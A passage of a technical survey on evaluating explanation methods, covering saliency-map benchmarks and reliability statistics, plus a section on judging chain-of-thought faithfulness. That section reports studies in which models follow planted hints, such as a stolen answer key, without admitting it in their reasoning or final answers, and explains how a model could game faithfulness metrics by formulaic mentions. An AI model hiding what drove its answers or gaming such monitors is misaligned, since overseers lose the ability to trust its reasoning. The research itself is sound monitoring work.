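The ranking of the explanation methods changed less, with a correlation of 0.89 between the rankings with and without the extra training. Unfamiliar gaps are therefore a moderate problem for ranking methods when only one patch is missing, though methods based on class activation maps no longer ranked highest after the network was trained on images with gaps. The problem could be much worse in deletion tests that remove most of the image.

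Because of the extra training, the scores apply to a slightly different network, as with ROAR. The probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Unlike ROAR, this procedure uses the same retrained network for every explanation method, so all the methods are tested under the same conditions.

### Whether the rankings hold for natural photographs

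Hesse and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", mainly because the findings agreed with earlier work. The 2024 study allows a more direct comparison because its test is close to single deletion on FunnyBirds.

Some results hold on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet. BagNet, a network that scores small patches separately and adds up the results, had the best overall score on FunnyBirds. On ImageNet, its explanations reached a correlation of 0.797, while no general-purpose method exceeded 0.25 on ResNet-50. Forms of integrated gradients were the best general-purpose methods on both datasets in the 2024 comparison. VGG-16 was easier to explain than ResNet-50 on both.

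Other FunnyBirds results do not carry over to ImageNet. Integrated gradients needs a reference image to start from, and a black one worked best on FunnyBirds, while one of random values worked best on ImageNet. On FunnyBirds, four of the five saliency methods that Hesse and colleagues tried on both the vision transformer and ResNet-50 had a higher single deletion score for the transformer, but on ImageNet, explanations of the transformer were generally worse. A developer could use FunnyBirds to find promising methods, but should not rely on it to choose between two similar ones or to pick their settings.

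The differences probably arise partly because the parts of an imaginary bird vary almost independently, so knowing its beak helps little in predicting its tail. Independence also made a large difference in Raman and colleagues' tests of concept bottleneck models. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of correlation directly, using tables of numbers. As the features became more strongly correlated, most methods became less faithful, and LIME's score fell by as much as 90%. Benchmarks with independent parts therefore probably make explanation methods look better than they would on photographs.

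Designers could make synthetic data more realistic by copying the correlations found in real data. Liu and colleagues did this with a collection of wines, each described by 11 chemical measurements and a quality rating. They trained some models on the real wines and others on simulated ones, and the explanations of the two sets of models were similar when tested on real wines. However, they could not check whether the ranking of the explanation methods carries over, because they could not compute the same scores on the real wines. Images are harder to imitate. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which presents a synthetic collection modelled on lung nodules, warns that its results do not transfer directly to real scans at the level of medical meaning.

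## Automatic judges of whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to monitor models by reading it, for example to catch one that is cheating on a test. This works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it gives the model's actual reasons for its answer. A model can write a sensible argument for an answer that it reached for another reason, and the reader would not see that reason.

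Annotators cannot label the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers plant a reason in the question and check whether it appears in the written reasoning.

### The hint test

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The tester asks the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, which is wrong. If the model now answers A, the hint has apparently changed its answer, and the tester keeps the case. The tester then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

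faithfulness rate = (kept cases in which the text acknowledges the hint) / (all kept cases)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions from two standard examinations. For each question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. Five kinds of written hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases.

The first half of the test measures reliance directly, by changing the input and rerunning the model. In a few of the kept cases, the answer may have changed for reasons unrelated to what the hint said, since any change of wording can alter an answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how often this happens.

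The second half needs a label for each of the 10,276 texts. Reading them all by hand would take too long, so a program labels each one by whether it acknowledges the hint, and these labels are the proxy annotations.

### Three sets of labels for the same texts

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, labelled all 10,276 texts in three ways. Word matching, which looks for 38 patterns such as a phrase about what the professor said, counted 74.4% of the texts as faithful. A combined pipeline, which accepts every text that matches a pattern and puts the rest to a vote by three language models, counted 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, applied a stricter test, whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer, and counted 69.7%.

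The three voting models received the same strict instructions as Sonnet, but they judged only the texts that matched no pattern. A text therefore passes the pipeline if it either mentions the hint in words that match a pattern or passes the vote, so the pipeline's rate can't be lower than the rate for word matching alone.

The pipeline and the strict judge also disagreed more often than the difference between their totals shows. They gave different labels to 2,768 texts, or 27%. Of these, 2,046 passed only the pipeline and 722 passed only the strict judge. These disagreements partly cancel in the totals, which differ by 12.9 points. Most of that gap comes from two kinds of hint.

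| Hint added to the question | Cases | Pipeline (%) | Strict judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Data tags around the question contain the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone got the answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

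The table leaves out word matching because Young's rates for the separate hints average about 82%, which does not fit the overall figure of 74.4%.

### Mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason

In an invented example, a tester asks a model which organ makes insulin, and it correctly answers "the pancreas". The tester then adds that a professor believes it is the liver, and the model switches to "the liver". Its chain of thought reads: "The professor thinks it is the liver. The liver stores and releases glucose, so the hormone that controls blood sugar should come from there."

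Word matching labels the text faithful because it mentions the professor. A strict judge labels it unfaithful because it presents the argument about glucose as the reason and the professor's opinion as a coincidence. If the text had read "I would have chosen the pancreas, but the professor is an expert", both methods would have labeled it faithful.

Mentioning the hint is therefore different from presenting it as a reason for the answer, and Young attributes most of the disagreement to this difference. With the professor hint, 883 texts passed only the pipeline and two passed only the strict judge. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often then argued for the answer as if they had worked it out independently.

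The strict criterion is better for measuring faithfulness. The experiment has already shown that the hint changed the answer, so a text that attributes the answer to the argument about glucose misreports what the model relied on. When word matching passes this text, it misses the failure. A mention of the hint may still be enough for someone who monitors a model for suspicious influences, because it tells them where to look.

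A better criterion doesn't guarantee correct labels. With the data tags, the strict judge was more generous than the other. In one of Young's examples, the text says only that an answer fits the "expected format", which Sonnet charitably read as a reference to the tags. Young had no human labels, so the study cannot show how often either judge misapplied its criterion.

### How the rankings change

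The table gives each model's faithfulness rate, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Word matching (%) | Pipeline (%) | Strict judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 (2) | 97.6 (2) | 89.9 (1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 (6) | 94.7 (5) | 84.9 (2) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 (9) | 71.9 (9) | 81.0 (3) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2 (3) | 96.0 (3) | 75.3 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 (4) | 94.8 (4) | 74.8 (5) |
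| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5 (5) | 91.2 (6) | 73.1 (6) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 (1) | 98.9 (1) | 68.3 (7) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 (8) | 75.1 (8) | 62.8 (8) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 (11) | 67.4 (10) | 60.9 (9) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 (7) | 80.2 (7) | 56.9 (10) |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 (10) | 66.5 (11) | 56.3 (11) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 (12) | 37.1 (12) | 39.7 (12) |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first for faithfulness under the pipeline but seventh under the strict judge, where its score is 30.6 points lower. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The order of the larger and smaller OLMo models also reverses, with the smaller one 8.3 points ahead under the pipeline and the larger one 24.1 points ahead under the strict judge.

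The problem is worse between studies. Young cites an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% and 94.8% in Young's study. The hints and the judge's instructions differed, and the version of the model may have too, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model.

### A perfect score for repeating the question

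A model could also score well under word matching without conveying anything about its reasoning. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* for the Counterfactual Test, which closely resembles the hint test. The tester inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. The score is the fraction of explanations that contain the inserted word, counting only cases where the word changed the model's answer.

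Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α even when its mention of a word is statistically independent of whether the word mattered. They prove that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, which means that such a model can get a perfect score.

The proof uses a model that picks its answers at random and copies out the whole question as its explanation. The copy contains every inserted word, so E is always 1, and so is its average over the cases where the answer changed. But the model picks its answers without regard to the inserted word, so I is independent of E. The random answers only simplify the proof. An ordinary model that copied out every question would also score 1, and E would carry no information about I because it would never vary.

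The hint test has the same weakness, since it counts only the cases in which the answer changed. A model that began every chain of thought by copying the question, hint included, would probably score close to 100% under word matching. A strict judge should reject a bare copy, but developers could train a model to end every text by saying that the hint decided its answer. This model would pass the strict judge even if it wrote the same sentence when it had ignored the hint, because the test discards the cases in which the answer did not change.

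As a remedy, Siegel and colleagues use those cases by computing the correlation between E and I over all insertions. Suppose 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. The correlation is then 0.56. The expected correlation is zero for a model that mentions words regardless of their effect.

The correlation also depends on how often the inserted words change the answer. If 50 of the 100 words had changed it, and the explanations had still mentioned 80% of the important words and 10% of the others, the correlation would have been 0.70. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second score, F-AUROC. They ask for explanations of several lengths, plot the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant ones, and measure the area under the curve. Uninformative explanations score 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

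Both remedies still rely on word matching, which misses synonyms and counts "this word is irrelevant" as a mention. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to detect mentions instead, but early results suggested that the models might introduce other errors.

### Testing the metrics on models of known faithfulness

Researchers can test a metric on a model whose reasons they already know, as Lee and colleagues did with handcrafted networks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this with language models by teaching them false facts. One version of a model learns that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first version, so a good metric should score it above "she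 is a lawyer" for that version.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics with two models on four tasks, and recorded how often each metric rated the faithful explanation higher. Only one metric did so more than half the time in all eight combinations of model and task. It rewords the chain of thought and measures how little this affects the answer. It was statistically significantly better than guessing in five of the eight combinations, and no metric was significantly better than guessing on the task that required several steps of reasoning. Another metric, filler tokens, replaces the chain of thought with dots and measures how much this affects the answer. On the fact-checking task, it rated the faithful explanation higher 82.4% of the time with one model and 28.0% with the other.

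Some of the low scores come from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure. Metrics that output only yes or no often give both explanations the same score, so the Counterfactual Test's score of 0% everywhere doesn't necessarily mean that it always ranked them backwards. The yes-or-no version of filler tokens scored 0.8% in the setting where the graded version scored 82.4%. The false facts were also unreliable on one task, which used analogies between cities and countries.

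Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, checked several metrics that measure what the answer depends on, without judging what the text says. One of them, KL-Nec, compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning:

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

Here P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought, A is the answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A higher KL-Nec should mean the model needs its reasoning more. Suppose a model with access to its reasoning gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. KL-Nec is 0.37 if blocking that access changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 if it changes them to 0.85 and 0.15.

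Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each text acknowledged the hint's influence. They judged that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's texts did, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. Gradient-based metrics ranked the two models in the same order, as did a measure of how well a separate model could predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The KL-Nec metric ranked them in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own.

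KL-Nec may still have measured what it was meant to. Blocking the reasoning leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that openly follows the professor could give the same answer without any reasoning. Its KL-Nec would be low, correctly, even though its written reasoning was honest about the hint.

The supposedly known order also came from automatic judges, so this tests one proxy against another. A different judge could reverse even a 35-point difference. In Young's data, switching from the pipeline to the strict judge turned a 27.0-point lead for Qwen3.5-27B over OLMo-3.1-32B into a 12.7-point deficit, a swing of almost 40 points. With only two models, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would also have an even chance of ordering them correctly.

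### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. A model's internal computation is spread over millions of numbers, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. A text that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but still faithful in what it does say. They offer three kinds of evidence.

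They first applied other tests to texts that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. For one small model on one set of questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in 61 of 158 cases with the professor hint, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases. This is weak support, because filler tokens such as these dots had given erratic results in their earlier study.

They then had models write many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts acknowledged the hint. This chance came close to 0.9 at k = 16 for one model with the professor hint, but it hardly rose with k for most models when hints were in data tags or marked by black squares. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this difference suggests incompleteness, because models that were faithful only at random should show similar growth for every hint.

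Simple arithmetic could produce the same contrast. If each text independently acknowledges the hint with probability q, the chance that at least one of k texts does so is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For 16 texts, this is 0.81 if q is 0.1, but only 0.02 if q is 0.001. A steep curve for one hint and a flat curve for another could therefore mean that models rarely acknowledge the first and almost never acknowledge the second. A user usually reads only one text.

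The best evidence comes from swapping the written reasoning between questions with and without the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 when there is no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 0.40, so the direct effect of the hint is 0.30. Removing the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with it gives 0.45, so the indirect effect, through the text, is 0.35. For three small models and the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect on all three tasks, even though the texts did not name the hint, so the reasoning influenced the answer and was not just added after the model had settled on one.

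But a text can influence the answer and still conceal why the reasoning went the way it did. In one of their examples, the reasoning under the hint treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to be kept clear, which makes the hinted answer look right. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the text, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the text describes how the model reached its decision. The swapping experiment supports causal faithfulness, but the hint test is about explanatory faithfulness. The hint's direct effect, which bypassed the text, was also often as large as its indirect effect through the text, and it was generally larger for hints in data tags.

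Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. They accept the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. A failed hint test is good evidence that the text left out something that changed the answer, which is what someone monitoring the model needs to know, but it is poor evidence that the text as a whole is unfaithful.

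### Comparisons that survive a change of judge

Young's 12 models form 66 pairs, and all three judges rank 49 of them in the same order. Of the other 17 pairs, 11 involve Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. Seed-1.6-Flash is always last, at least 10 points behind the next model, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is always first or second. Within model families, every judge ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale above the older DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B above the older QwQ-32B. Some of the other consistent rankings depend on tiny differences, such as the half a point between Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 under the strict judge.

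Comparisons between hints depend more on the judge. *Lie to Me* concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge hints that involve social pressure, such as the professor's opinion. The strict judge's results support this, but in the pipeline's results, models acknowledge the professor hint most often. In both sets of results, models acknowledge the stolen answer key more often than their own supposed earlier answer.

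A large difference measured with a single judge can also be informative if the judge's errors affect both measurements similarly. Young used the same keyword lists to search the models' reasoning and their final answers to the user. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, and the gap appeared in all 12 models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also omit the hint because they are brief. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

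Young recommends that researchers report a range across judges, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of one number. That would discourage readers from treating small differences between models as real. But the range is not a margin of error, because all three judges read only the text and can make the same mistakes. A model that had learned to attribute its answers to every hint it saw would score close to 100% with all of them.

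## Reliability tests for the metrics themselves

Researchers can measure how much judges agree when labeling the same texts, even if nobody knows which judge is right. They have run similar checks on the metrics that score saliency maps. These checks need no ground truth because they measure only reliability. A metric whose results are mostly chance can't measure faithfulness, so reliability is necessary, but a reliable metric may still measure something else.

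### Saliency methods as tests, images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their checks from psychological testing. In their analogy, the classifier is the test-taker, each saliency method is a test, each image is a rater who gives all the tests, and the metric is the scoring rule. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, but it helps to separate three kinds of consistency.

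Inter-rater reliability treats each image as a rater and measures how consistently a metric ranks methods across images. If a metric ranks Grad-CAM above the plain gradient on one photograph, it should do so on most others. Otherwise the ranking is little help in choosing a method for a new photograph.

Inter-method reliability is the extent to which different methods score well on the same images. Internal consistency is the extent to which different metrics agree. If two metrics both measure faithfulness, a map that scores well on one should tend to score well on the other.

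Psychologists also check whether a test gives the same result when repeated. Tomsett and colleagues skipped this check because their saliency methods and classifier always return the same output for the same image.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The usual statistic for inter-rater reliability is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if the rankings differ more than expected by chance. For rankings without ties, the disagreement between two ranks is the square of their difference.

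In this invented example, a metric ranks two saliency methods and an edge detector on three images.

| | Method A | Method B | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For method A, the squared differences between the three pairs of images are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Method B also averages 0.67 and the edge detector averages 0, so Dₒ is 0.44. Dₑ is the mean squared difference across all 36 possible pairs of the nine pooled ranks. Of these pairs, 18 differ by one rank and 9 by two, so Dₑ is (18 × 1 + 9 × 4) / 36 = 1.5. Alpha is 1 − 0.44/1.5, or 0.70.

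Without the edge detector, Dₒ rises to 0.67 and Dₑ falls to 0.60, so alpha is −0.11. All the agreement came from the metric ranking the edge detector last every time. Alpha would also have been 0.70 if the metric had ranked it first every time, because the formula doesn't depend on which order is right.

### An edge detector among the saliency methods

Tomsett and colleagues tested a small network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, into ten classes with 86% accuracy. They used all 10,000 test images and four saliency methods: the size of the gradient, input × gradient, deep Taylor decomposition and a version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They also included a Sobel edge detector, whose maps look much like saliency maps but don't depend on the network.

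Their main metric is a deletion test that averages the fall in the classifier's probability over L steps, removing one pixel at each step:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], summed over k = 1 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals. A large fall is good if the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a small fall is good if the least relevant are. Another metric, faithfulness, replaces pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's saliency with the change in the output. To save computing time, the researchers used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image.

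The table gives alpha for each metric, with L = 100 for the deletion tests. The researchers filled the removed pixels either with the average value over the data set or with random colours.

| Metric | Average fill, with edge detector | Average fill, without | Random fill, with edge detector | Random fill, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
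| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha, 0.48, is well below the customary minimum of 0.65. It is also partly due to the edge detector, which the metric consistently ranked low when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Without the edge detector, alpha fell to 0.37.

A low rank for an edge detector is expected, but when the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition got the best average scores. Both give low saliency to large patches of a single colour, and painting over such patches removes little information from a picture. An edge detector can therefore score well consistently because of how photographs look, whatever the network has learned. This network may well rely on edges, but the edge detector would produce the same map for a network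 that did not.

A consistent ranking can thus come from something other than faithfulness, including when methods are scored against boxes. In the example of the 100 bird photographs, the method that always marks the bird passes every time, so it never scores below the faithful method, and the resulting ranking is consistent but wrong.

The metrics also agreed poorly with one another. Across images, the correlation between single-pixel faithfulness and deletion of the most relevant pixels ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The correlation between deleting the most relevant pixels first and deleting the least relevant first ranged from 0.11 to 0.77. Here a positive correlation indicates disagreement, because a large fall in probability counts in a map's favor in the first order and against it in the second. The correlation is probably positive because some images are easy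 to disrupt, so the classifier loses confidence whichever pixels are deleted first.

Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and say their results show that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own models.

### The same tests on mosaics

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the tests to scores that use labels instead of perturbation. They used mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class the saliency map should explain. Positive saliency on those two tiles counts as correct, as does negative saliency on the other two, so they can compute standard classifier scores. Precision is the share of positive saliency that falls on the right tiles. Sensitivity is the share of saliency on the right tiles that is positive, and specificity is the share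 of saliency on the wrong tiles that is negative.

The table gives the alphas for the four methods that produce both positive and negative saliency: integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP and B-cos (a type of network that produces its own maps). The ImageNet results come from 10,000 mosaics, and the last column comes from 200 mosaics of two similar breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog.

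| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-11 | Two dog breeds, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| F1 (combines precision and sensitivity) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Fresz and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable in most cases and can help a user choose between saliency methods if the user looks at more than one score. This conclusion is generous if 0.65 is the minimum acceptable value, since only four of the ten ImageNet values reach it. Still, most of the ten are higher than any value in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

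The highest alpha values are the least reassuring, because they occurred where the scores should have been nearly random. Fresz and colleagues chose the two dog breeds because they expected the networks to be unable to tell them apart. Alpha for precision was roughly as expected, but alpha for sensitivity reached 0.98.

The balance between positive and negative saliency probably explains this. B-cos produces hardly any negative saliency. A method that scatters its saliency at random over the mosaic and makes 95% of it positive will have a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.05 on every mosaic. A random method that makes half its saliency positive will score about 0.5 on both. Sensitivity will always rank the first method higher and specificity will always rank it lower, so both scores will have an alpha near 1 even though they contain no information about what the network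 relied on.

Fresz and colleagues noticed that B-cos had high precision but low specificity for this reason, and they warn that no method did well on every score. They also point out that a map with a single bright pixel on a correct tile would have perfect precision. They did not compute alpha between different scores because they could already see from the results that the scores usually ranked the methods differently.

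### Later checks

Several later studies adopted or extended these tests. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on nine saliency methods and three dummy methods: random noise, a Sobel filter and a fixed bright blob in the middle of the image, similar to the centre baseline. None of the six faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummies low for every network and data set.

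One of these metrics, Selectivity, removes patches in order of saliency. It was the only one whose rankings barely depended on the colour used to fill the gaps, with rank correlations above 0.85 between fills. A researcher who looked only for consistency would therefore have picked it, but with ResNet-50 it gave random noise a good rank.

A metric's reliability also depends on how the network was trained. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, kept the metrics fixed and changed the training of a ResNet-50. Two of their changes were to include partly masked or blurred images, much as FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts, and to use a training objective that discourages overconfidence. With both changes, alpha on photographs of cars rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. Averaged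 over five data sets and eight metrics, alpha rose by about 0.07.

Gomez and Mouchère point out that a benchmark can use fewer images when its rankings are more consistent. The gain in consistency probably means that the retrained network handles altered images better. It does not show that the rankings became more accurate, and they now describe a different classifier, as in ROAR.

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) extended the checks to maps that explain why a model is uncertain. Two of its metrics are meant to measure whether added uncertainty shows up in the explanation. One tests whether an input feature rises in the ranking when its value is made abnormal. The other compares the explanation with a mathematical approximation of what it should be. Across individual samples, the correlation between the two metrics was close to zero.

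But on the wine data, both metrics on average rated the three methods based on gradients or relevance well above LIME and SHAP. The metrics agreed about which methods were better, but not about which samples had better explanations. Internal consistency, as Tomsett and colleagues define it, measures only agreement about samples, so two metrics can have low internal consistency and still agree about methods.

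### How much disagreement could be noise

Random error in two metrics makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A metric's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences instead of random error. If the errors in two metrics are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose two metrics have a true correlation of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. The observed correlation is then only 0.90 × √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.36. A researcher might conclude that the metrics measure different things, when the correlation is low mostly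 because the second metric is noisy.

The alphas don't work as the reliabilities in the formula. With the average fill and without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37 for one deletion order and 0.23 for the other. These values would cap the observed correlation at √(0.37 × 0.23), or 0.29, but Tomsett and colleagues observed 0.77 for SHAP's maps.

The mismatch arises because alpha describes how consistent the order of the methods is across images, while the correlation of 0.77 describes how the scores of one method vary from image to image. The reliability in the formula should be how closely the score for a given map would repeat. With the average fill, the deletion test returns the same score every time, so there is no random error of this kind to correct for. The single-pixel metric has some, because a different choice of 100 pixels would give a different score.

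Rankings that differ between images are also not necessarily wrong. If a method is more faithful for frogs than for trucks, a perfect metric will rank it differently on the two, and alpha will fall.

Alpha measures reliability on single images, but most published comparisons average over hundreds or thousands, which cancels much of the random variation. In test theory, if one rating has reliability r, the mean of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so a reliability of 0.10 for one image becomes 0.92 for the mean of 100 images. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports the same pattern in human ratings of explanation quality. Individual raters agreed poorly, and averages of about 24 ratings were more reliable, though still only modestly so. A low alpha is therefore a good reason to distrust a ranking on a single new image, but a weaker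 reason to distrust an average over a large test set.

Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), five people rated explanations for 30 news claims. Alpha on the raw ratings was between 0.10 and 0.36, while Kendall's W, which measures agreement about rank order, was between 0.64 and 0.79 for the same ratings.

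### Criteria that disagree without any noise

Correcting for noise makes sense only if two metrics are meant to measure the same quantity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega) shows that accepted criteria of faithfulness can rank two explanations in opposite orders even when every measurement is exact.

Three criteria for judging an explanation are infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the output changes an explanation predicts and the actual changes, so lower is better. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the features the explanation identifies are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better.

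Their example is a model with four features that are either on or off. The model's score is 20 when all four are on, and switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation consists of a number for every feature and a list of the two features with the highest numbers.

| Numbers assigned to features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
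|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row predicts all four drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. It is the worst of the three on the other criteria, partly because the model's score is just 1 when features 1 and 2 are the only ones on. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank the other two explanations differently. Repeating the measurements would give the same numbers, so there is no random error for the attenuation formula to correct. But Shanklin and colleagues built this model to make their point, and it doesn't show how often such reversals happen with real models.

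### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write each criterion in a common form:

faithfulness = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

The comparisons, ν, are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment, ℓ, defines a good response, given the model's scores s for the original and altered inputs. The aggregation, 𝒜, combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form, including the five below.

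| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen changes | How closely the explanation predicts the change in score | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | Drop in score | One comparison |
| Deletion | Inputs missing more and more of the top-ranked features | Drop in score | Mean |
| Insertion | Inputs with more and more of the top-ranked features restored | Score reached | Mean |
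| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs missing random sets of features | Drop in score, paired with the total saliency of the set | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and deletion assess the same thing and differ only in their comparisons. Deletion tests whether the output depends on the marked features, while insertion tests whether those features are enough to produce it.

Shanklin and colleagues argue from this that faithfulness is an incompletely specified concept. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation makes accurate claims about the model, but a heat map can be read as making different claims. In the example with the cat's two eyes, a map might mark only the left one. The map is right if the mark means that the left eye is enough to produce the output, but wrong if it means that the output would change without that eye. The evaluator has to decide which claim to test, and Shanklin and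 colleagues think how the explanation will be used should guide that choice.

Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values. Suppose late payments add 3 to an applicant's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. A Shapley method splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons. If the lender had recorded the credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

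Splitting the joint effect is a defensible way to assign responsibility, but it serves this applicant badly. No reliability test could determine whether the notice should aim to assign responsibility or to help the applicant.

### Bad measurement or a different question

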